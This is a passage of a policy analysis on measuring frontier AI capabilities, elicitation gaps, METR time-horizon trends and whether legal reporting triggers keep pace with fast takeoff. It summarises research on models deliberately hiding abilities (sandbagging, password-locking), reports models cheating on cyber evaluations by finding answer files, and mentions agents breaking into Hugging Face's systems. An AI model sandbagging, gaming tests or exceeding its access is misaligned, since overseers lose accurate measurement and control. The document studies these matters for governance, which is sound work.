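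This is a problem for laws that depend on what a model can do, because legal definitions of capability seldom specify how many copies of the model may work together. A company could have tested the new model on 1 September with one agent and an hour per problem, and truthfully reported that it couldn't solve Navier–Stokes. Four days later the system had solved it. Whether the model had the ability on 1 September depends on how many copies the definition allows.

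### Experiments with hidden abilities

When a tester fails to find an ability in an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the model had it. Researchers have avoided this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and measuring how much of it others can recover. They do this partly because future models might underperform on purpose when they recognize a test.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries little information.

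The method worked less well when the examples were poor. Locked models trained on a weak model's demonstrations outperformed that model but fell short of their own full ability, however many examples they saw. When researchers had no good examples but could recognize a good answer, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) often recovered the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations.

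*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) set two teams against each other. One team prepared five models, of which two had hidden abilities and three were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had to tell them apart. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, and it classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, it could also fine-tune the models, and it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would on average.

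The testers failed to identify which models had hidden abilities, but they did much better at drawing those abilities out. A single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both locked models. It also improved some of the decoys, so the testers couldn't treat improvement as proof of a hidden ability. This matters less for a safety test, since a regulator mostly needs to know what the model can do. But training on tasks where the models already performed at full ability did not restore their performance on the others.

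These experiments could overstate how much ability tests usually miss. The first team built its models specifically to defeat the testers, whereas in most real cases nobody is hiding an ability, and the tester misses it by using a weak scaffold or too small a budget.

Experiments on locked models could also make elicitation look too easy. Taylor and colleagues warn that these models may be easier to unlock than models that deliberately underperform. Their testers also had demonstrations from a stronger model and questions with clear right answers. A tester looking for a new kind of cyberattack has neither, because producing a correct demonstration would mean inventing the attack. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that many earlier locked models were so easy to unlock that success on them mainly reflects weak locks.

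Password experiments also do not show what a model could do with new tools, more time or thousands of copies, because the hidden skill is one the model can already use. They are therefore better evidence about which elicitation methods work than about how large the gap usually is.

### Why a negative result is a lower bound

A positive test settles the matter, because the model has done the thing. A negative test shows only that the methods the tester tried did not work. Let s(m) be the model's score with elicitation method m, T the set of methods the tester tried, and A the set of all methods that someone could reasonably use. The elicitation gap is:

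G = max s(m) over A − max s(m) over T

Since A includes everything in T, the gap can be zero but never negative. The word "reasonably" excludes methods that themselves supply the ability. In an example from Greenblatt and colleagues, a prompt may ask the model to act as a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a claim about capability that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

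The formula works only if scores reflect a model's real ability, and scores can also be too high. On 21 July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that passes by finding the answer file hasn't shown that it can hack, so testers need to check successes as well as failures.

Some negative results are still much more convincing than others. METR (2026) argues in a note on measuring models that reporting a single number is fine if the score stays flat as the budget rises. If the score is still climbing when the test ends, the number mostly reflects where the tester stopped. In a 2026 ICML talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes publishing the whole curve of performance against computing power and updating companies' safety frameworks to match. In its March guidelines, METR (2024) suggested a less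 demanding check, in which testers do some basic elicitation and then study the remaining failures. A model that fails because it misreads a tool's output probably needs only a small fix to succeed, while one that doesn't understand the problem is further from success.

### Whether thorough elicitation before release closes the gap

Developers can reply that this calls for better tests, and that a company that thoroughly elicits its model's abilities before release will leave little for others to find. Most large developers have promised something like this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve company policies as they stood in December 2025 and found that seven included commitments on elicitation.

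OpenAI committed to testing with the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Microsoft mentions fine-tuning and set-ups with several agents in its policy. Anthropic, in its own policy, asked testers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results even with the resources of a realistic attacker. In Europe, the Code of Practice requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art.

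Some of the evidence supports the developers. METR's additions to GPT-4 barely improved its performance, AISI's extra tokens did not raise scores on the medical benchmark, and one demonstration was enough to unlock the password-locked models. For skills like these, a careful tester with a few weeks can probably bring out most of what the model can do.

The reply is much weaker for hacking and mathematics, where performance keeps rising with the budget and a test has to stop at some point. A test also can't include techniques that don't exist yet. OpenAI acknowledges this in its policy, which treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The fuller text in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a promise to watch for new techniques and reassess "as needed", but sets no date for reassessing.

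Anthropic's more definite policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, or sooner if the model's scores on automated tests rose by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in compute. Several techniques in the 2023 estimates exceed that threshold on some benchmarks, so a single new technique could reach it in a day. But the scores would rise only if someone reran the tests with the new technique. Otherwise, the new assessment could be delayed for the full six months.

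Another weakness of the "realistic attacker" standard is that it doesn't account for the developer's own use of the model, which can draw on far more computing power than criminals have. The standard makes sense for judging what criminals could do with a released model, but a company that tests for what a small group could achieve with $10,000 would learn little about what its own staff could do with 10,000 agents. Internal use at that scale can begin long before release. Even for outsiders, the standard will go out of date if, as AISI expects, falling token prices let more people afford large token budgets.

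A company could deal with part of this by testing at several budgets, repeating the tests on a schedule and setting its thresholds below the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues recommended such a safety buffer in 2023. How wide the buffer needs to be depends partly on how quickly people discover better ways to use a model, and these experiments don't measure that speed.

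## How far capability moves while a deadline runs

Whether 15 days is a long time to wait for a report depends on how much AI systems improve in 15 days. If some measure of capability doubles every d days, then over a lag of L days it grows by a factor of:

F = 2^(L/d)

How far capability moves before a deadline depends on the measure used. The usual choice is METR's time horizon, which works like AISI's measure for hacking but covers software tasks and requires a model to succeed only half the time. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days), and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

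The table applies the formula to several lags. The 110-day column uses METR's figure. The 55-day column is for a company whose models improve twice as fast, and the 10-day column is for a hypothetical fast takeoff.

| Lag | Days | Growth if d = 110 | Growth if d = 55 | Growth if d = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's incident deadline | 3 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| California's incident deadline | 15 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.8 |
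| Internal use of Mythos Preview before its announcement | 42 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 18 |
| OpenAI's agents, from reaching the internet to containment | 55 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 45 |
| One quarterly summary | 90 | 1.76 | 3.11 | 512 |
| Longest silence with quarterly tests and summaries | 182 | 3.15 | 9.9 | About 300,000 |
| The invented company's whole lag | 205 | 3.64 | 13 | About 1.5 million |

Suppose the best model today can handle a 40-hour task. At METR's pace, the best model would handle 44-hour tasks when a 15-day report came due, about 70-hour tasks after 90 days and 146-hour tasks after 205. At the current pace, capability therefore grows little during California's reporting window alone, and much more during the delays around it. In the last column, the task length grows from one week to almost ten years in 90 days, and after 205 days the result no longer corresponds to any real task. The formula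 also assumes that d stays constant during the lag, which is false if progress accelerates.

Real models improve in steps. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that METR's estimate of the length of tasks Claude could do rose from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. If a company finished a new model every 76 days, a 15-day window would include a new model about one time in five. Most reports would then describe the company's best model, but the rest would describe a model whose successor could already do tasks more than twice as long.

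### How reliable the time horizon is

METR gives models tasks that people have also done, then estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. In its original data, this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of 1.34 in 90 days, instead of 1.76.

The figures for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to roughly 400 days of progress at the current pace. Some of the uncertainty is about how long the tasks take humans. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

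In a re-analysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the 90-day factor stays between about 1.67 and 1.88. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

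That is awkward for lawmakers, because a legal threshold normally applies to a particular model, not a trend. If a law had imposed a duty on models with a time horizon of at least 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it covered Opus 4.6. Even an uncertain estimate may come late. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may not measure a model until some time after release, and may skip some releases.

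The same multiple of task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises with task length roughly as METR assumed. Current models passed that range long ago, so the problem affects the earlier part of the trend more than the latest part.

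### The Epoch index and tests of judgment

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. The scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80. The doubling formula therefore doesn't apply, and progress is measured in points per year. Epoch AI reported in September that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 0.6 points in 15 days and 3.5 in 90.

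In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about 130 days. One model above the trend is weak evidence that the trend has changed, but Epoch AI has also found acceleration in three of the four capability measures it tested.

Models are still weaker at work that takes judgment than at coding. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of employees. The difference probably comes from training. Developers can automatically check a program or a calculation and reward the model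 for getting it right, which is harder when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these measurements depend mostly on models that outsiders can use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also used the company's internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

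METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. Across that range, 90 days of work at Anthropic would bring as much progress as 99 to 261 days did at the old rate, with a central estimate of 171.

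When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

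Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by public models alone, progress could look steady apart from a single jump at Mythos Preview. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation much harder to defend. A regulator that sees only released models is therefore likely to notice a change of pace late.

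### Two risk reports and the redacted evidence

METR also reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February and August risk reports. In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. A survey of how staff used the model had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

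METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field since its release. That reasoning is sensible for a model already in use, but a regulator couldn't have relied on it in February. Much of Anthropic's own evidence was also private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration among the evidence the report substantially relied on.

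By the August report, Anthropic's figures were close to its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The public report acknowledged that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed less certainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was probably too high, but also called exceeding two overall "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

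METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days after 15 July, which is slightly more than one doubling by the formula above. When the public learned of the doubt, the best models could therefore probably do tasks twice as long as in July. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that, on the basis of expected progress, it had met the threshold.

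Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to list what it couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers, which is a serious reason because a detailed account of what made research faster could help every competitor do the same.

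An outsider deciding whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two would have a central estimate of 1.9, an interval that contains two, and a figure of 1.4 when other developers were included. The unredacted evidence might settle the question, but the outsider can't see it and has to rely on METR's account of what it implies. METR itself says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also says it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions, which gives an evaluator some reason to be lenient. METR criticized them anyway, which counts in its favour, but a legal decision with penalties attached would need stronger evidence. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

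### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI tools became useful. If research had sped up as much, every lag in the table would cover far more progress. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

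People's own estimates are lower and vary widely. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants thought AI had made them about three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

Estimates from early 2026 were lower still for research as a whole. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites a fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported with Mythos Preview, but thinks a 1.6-fold gain is more realistic and calculates that it would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* also uses 1.6 for engineering and estimates about 1.15 for overall progress.

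Cotra works in the other direction, from METR's doubling of overall progress back to the help researchers must be getting. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms, and AI speeds up only the algorithms. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up labour by a factor u speeds up algorithmic progress only by √u. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. The overall speed-up A is then:

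A = (1 − s) + s√u

Cotra's figures imply that s is between a half and two thirds, so researchers would have to work 6 to 9 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models.

The same formula with u = 1.6 gives an overall speed-up of 1.13 to 1.18, close to the sceptics' estimates. So the two sides mostly agree on how labour turns into progress but disagree about how much faster researchers have become. Part of the gap arises because the low estimates were for models from the spring. But Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, well below METR's estimate.

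If AI caused only 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the formula implies that researchers would have to be 4 to 6 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. That is less surprising than a tenfold speedup, but still far above 1.6.

METR has started a direct experiment that could narrow the range. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups used AI, so the gain over working without it could be much larger. But the pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result, so it can't show how much AI speeds up a laboratory's less clear-cut decisions about what to research.

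### What a growth factor can miss

Once a model solves nearly every task in a benchmark, a much better model gets almost the same score, so progress can appear to slow when it hasn't. METR's older set of tasks had nearly reached that point by March, which is one reason the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide, and METR notes that Anthropic's internal benchmarks have the same problem. METR added longer tasks in November, but they are expensive to create and take people weeks to complete.

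Doubling the score also doesn't mean that the danger has doubled. Suppose a particular cyberattack takes an expert 20 hours, and a model can carry it out once its horizon reaches 20 hours. At METR's pace, a model with an 18-hour horizon would be about 17 days from that point, while one with a 5-hour horizon would be 220 days away. A 15-day delay matters far more in the first case, although the horizon grows by a factor of 1.10 in both. Beyond 20 hours, another doubling might add little to this danger, or it might make a worse attack possible.

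Averages can hide a jump in one dangerous skill. In a simple average of 37 tests, a 30-point jump on one test raises the average by less than a point. The Epoch index uses a more complicated method, but it may have hidden a similar jump in Mythos Preview. Anthropic was alarmed enough by the model's hacking ability to restrict its release, yet Todd reports outside estimates that put the model on the index's existing trend. On Anthropic's version of the index, which may give more weight to coding and work by agents, the same model represented about six months of progress in two months. A regulator watching only the Epoch index in April would have had little reason to examine Mythos Preview more closely than any other model.

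## Whether very fast progress defeats after-the-fact triggers

At the current pace, a careful company can notice a new ability, report it and add safeguards before its models have doubled in capability more than once or twice. Some researchers expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and then improve too quickly for this to work. On that view, a law that waits for evidence will fail however short its deadlines are. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

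1. An after-the-fact trigger starts a duty only once someone has measured a capability or a harm has occurred.
2. Measuring the capability, deciding what the result means, reporting it and acting on it take some minimum time.
3. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from the level that sets off the duty to the level the duty guards against in less than that time.
4. The company keeps developing and using the AI in the meantime.
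5. Therefore the duty takes effect too late.

The conclusion depends on premise 4, which is easy to overlook, because a company that stopped at the first warning could take as long as it liked to do everything else.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that "post-hoc evaluations don't work when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable". That is true even if AI improves slowly, since a law that waits for a catastrophe can't prevent it. The **proposals** also warn of a problem that does depend on speed, which is that by the time people agree that AI has fully automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

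Agreement can take a long time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of a law on reporting cyber incidents that still has no settled definition of an incident after four years. This is an extreme case, because writing a definition for a whole country is slower than applying one to a single test result. But companies that expect very fast progress also doubt that governments are ready for it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) describes early signs of AI speeding up its own development and predicts problems that existing institutions aren't equipped to handle.

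### The buffer between warning and danger

Whether a trigger works depends on how far the warning level is from the dangerous one. Let W be the capability level that sets off the duty, H the higher level at which the danger begins, d the doubling time in days and L the lag. AI needs log₂(H/W) doublings to get from W to H, so the duty arrives in time only if:

d × log₂(H/W) > L

Suppose a law sets its warning level at a model that can carry out a 10-hour cyberattack, and the danger it guards against begins at 40 hours. The buffer is fourfold, or two doublings. At a doubling time of 105 days, close to METR's current estimate for software tasks, it lasts 210 days. The invented company's lag was 205 days, so its restrictions would arrive five days before the danger begins. At a doubling time of 10 days, the buffer lasts only 20 days, and the company's committee took that long just to decide what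 its test result meant.

If a trigger waits for the dangerous event itself, H equals W and the buffer is zero, so the inequality fails at any doubling time. The AI Futures Project makes this point about irreversible harm. Triggers that respond to smaller incidents are different, because a minor escape can serve as a warning of a worse one.

The formula also assumes that the test measures W correctly. If a model can really do g times as much as the test shows, the condition becomes:

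d × log₂(H/(g × W)) > L

With g = 2, half of the fourfold buffer is gone before the test gives a warning. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking estimates imply a much larger gap, about sevenfold, between results on a small token budget and a large one. A regulator who tested on the small budget would get the 10-hour warning when the model could already carry out attacks of about 70 hours, well past the dangerous level. Poor elicitation can therefore defeat a trigger even without a takeoff.

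### When each doubling takes less time than the last

In the fastest scenarios the doubling time doesn't stay constant, because each improvement in AI speeds up the research that produces the next one. If the first doubling takes d days and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, with r below 1, then all the doublings together take:

d + dr + dr² + … = d / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 90 days (d = 90) and each later one takes half as long as the one before (r = ½), all the doublings together take 180 days. A company sending quarterly summaries would send its first after one doubling and its second at about day 180, when the doublings are complete.

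How long a buffer lasts therefore depends on how far the takeoff has gone when AI reaches the warning level. The table shows how many days a fourfold buffer lasts if the first doubling takes 90 days. The last column shows the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

| Doublings completed before the warning | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
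| 0 | 135 | 153 | 198 |
| 1 | 68 | 107 | 238 |
| 2 | 34 | 75 | 285 |
| 3 | 17 | 52 | 342 |
| 4 | 8 | 37 | 411 |

The invented company's engineers needed 35 days to install the promised restrictions. If testing and deciding took no time, the restrictions would still be in time after four doublings with r = 0.7, but would be too late after two doublings with r = 0.5.

Taken literally, the formula gives infinite progress in finite time, which can't happen. One limit is on the total gain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes that after AI fully automates AI research, software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reaches effective limits, which is roughly 20 to 53 doublings. In a comment on the paper, an author concedes that these estimates are "especially speculative".

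A limit that far away would not help a regulator. With r = ½, the first 20 doublings would take all but about 15 seconds of the 180 days, which also shows how unrealistic the simple formula becomes.

A minimum time for each doubling would help much more. Suppose experiments and training prevent any doubling from taking less than 10 days. The first four doublings would take about 169 days in total, but every later one would take 10, so a fourfold buffer would always last at least 20 days. A regulator could check whether the whole process, from test to safeguards, fits into 20 days. The dispute about fast takeoffs is mostly about whether such a minimum exists and how long it is.

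### The models behind fast-takeoff scenarios

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a company whose AI becomes a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher and then a superintelligence, all within months in 2027. In its takeoff model, which held computing power fixed, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 90 days, the whole series would take 300 days.

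AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later revision by the same authors, divides the process into three stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without human help. The second and third stages depend heavily on "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model bases its estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

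In the new median case, research taste alone doesn't produce an accelerating takeoff, since each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings got shorter, and 17% were at least as aggressive as the *AI 2027* model. These percentages exclude growth in computing power and the contribution of automated coding. With both included, the model gives a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coding to superintelligence takes no longer than the median in *AI 2027*.

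Eli Lifland, a co-author, adjusted the model's results for things it omits and put the chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years. A one-year takeoff would leave time for four quarterly summaries, though California's quarterly rule allows up to 182 days without one, which is half that time. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, uses an example in which AI takes a year and a half to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. That is more than two and a half times the invented company's lag, so even this example leaves room to respond to an early warning, though perhaps not to a series of them.

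Their forecasts have moved in both directions. The December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the original, mainly because they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before that point. By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, had moved his median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has run at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

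Forethought's researchers focus on whether improvements in software alone could sustain a takeoff. This depends mainly on the return on research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the return is above one, each improvement adds more than enough research capacity to produce the next, and progress accelerates. If it is below one, progress slows unless something else, such as more chips, keeps it going.

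Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single return hides two requirements. AI must become able to do more kinds of research task (capability), and it must do more work per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do (efficiency). Suppose research needs every task in fixed proportions, and AI does nine tenths of them instantly. Even if people concentrate on the remaining tenth, research goes at most ten times as fast. Expanding the range of tasks without gains in efficiency is also not enough, because the same chips are divided among more tasks.

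Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the return on capability and 1.07 for the return on efficiency. The efficiency figure comes from dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research labour:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

In 49% of the simulations, the capability and efficiency returns both exceeded one, which is the condition for an explosion in this model. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover uncertain published estimates. The finding that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations is firmer. The capability estimate uses a time horizon that doubles every 131 days. Using METR's current figure of 110 days would raise the capability return to about 4.1, but efficiency would still be the lower of the two.

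An explosion in this technical sense could still be slow enough for a regulator that relies on quarterly reports. In Tadepalli's formula, a return of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5%. If one such doubling took 90 days, the next would take about 86, and the whole series would last more than five years. The return would have to be 2 for each doubling to take half as long as the one before, and that is near the top of Tadepalli's 95% interval for the lower return (0.44 to 2.21).

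### Computing power and slow experiments

The best-known objection to a software-only takeoff is that AI researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. A laboratory that suddenly gained a million AI researchers would still have the same chips, so it could run no more large experiments than before.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce chips. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution is about zero, so more labour achieves very little without more computing power. Data on research computing and wages were limited, and the evidence doesn't settle which model is right. If the second is right,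 premise 3 probably fails while the supply of chips grows at an ordinary pace.

Supporters of fast takeoff reply that better research taste lets a company learn more from each experiment. Lifland also expects companies with abundant AI labour to shift toward research that needs fewer large experiments, which estimates from past research can't capture. AI could also speed up chip design and production. Lifland concedes that this takes longer than software research, but thinks a year might be enough to make a substantial difference. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the bottleneck is weaker, but they don't show that it disappears. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't show this either, because that model leaves out experimental computing entirely.

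Some steps also take time however many researchers and chips a company has. A new training method doesn't improve a company's best model until the company trains one with it. The AI Futures Project left this retraining time out of its takeoff model until 2026, and adding it lowered the model's estimated chance of very fast takeoffs. In a footnote to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its forecasters acknowledge that there may be similar delays they haven't thought of. In a quarter of the simulations, one of them allowed for these by requiring at least six months between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts.

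If that minimum were real, it would last about as long as the 182 days that the quarterly rule allows to pass without a report, so there would be no time to act on the report. A company that tested monthly and reported within days would still have most of the six months left to act.

Better scaffolding or more running time can also improve a system's performance within days, without retraining, so a minimum based on training runs may not apply to some dangerous abilities, such as hacking.

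### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University raise a different objection, predicting that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society will be slow, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a capability from developing products and from the spread of those products through society. A model may be able to do a lawyer's work years before law firms have changed enough to let it.

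On this account, danger depends on how AI is used as well as on what it can do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives companies and governments several points at which to intervene. They therefore reject premise 3. In their view, even if a model passed every test within a week, it would become dangerous later, after hospitals, banks or armies had adopted it, so rules that respond to evidence would have time to work. In the summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend reducing uncertainty and making society resilient, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

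*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields and that benchmarks can overstate practical usefulness, but argues that AI may still change human life more than any earlier technology. Even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly, an AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately. Anthropic, for example, let its staff use Mythos Preview widely after a 24-hour review. Models can also harm an organization whether or not it has adopted them, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's computers.

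So the argument is strong for harms that need other people's cooperation, such as mass unemployment, and weak for cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The July intrusion does support the case for resilience, since Hugging Face detected the attack and recovered. It is much less certain that defenders could do the same against systems that doubled in ability every 10 days, although defenders would have faster AI too.

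Narayanan and Kapoor add in their newsletter, Normal Tech, that technical progress is easier to predict than social effects. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but this hadn't happened on the scale they feared. The psychological effects of chatbots, meanwhile, surprised most observers. This is a problem for any law that lists the harms it will respond to, even if harms arrive slowly.

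### Triggers that fire once and triggers that must fire again

A trigger can still work despite a fast takeoff if it creates a standing duty. It then needs to fire in time only once, which can happen before the takeoff starts.

A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper argues for attaching duties to large AI developers rather than to particular models or uses. Under such a law, if an official determined in 2026 that a company was covered, it would still be covered in 2028, however much its models had improved. California's SB 53 partly works this way, because its framework duties attach to large developers.

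Whether a standing duty still works in a fast takeoff depends on whether anyone has to measure something new before it requires action. California's quarterly summaries are a standing duty that depends on new measurements. A duty to keep model weights secure applies whether or not anyone has found a new ability, and so does the AI Futures Project's proposed rule that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

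Suppose instead that a law has a series of warning levels, each triggering a stricter duty. With r = ½, a first doubling of 90 days, a lag of 50 days and fourfold buffers, the duties would take effect in time for levels reached at the start or after one doubling. They would be too late for every later level, because the time available would fall from 68 days to 34, then 17, then 8. Legislators could therefore learn little from early successes about whether the next duty would take effect in time.

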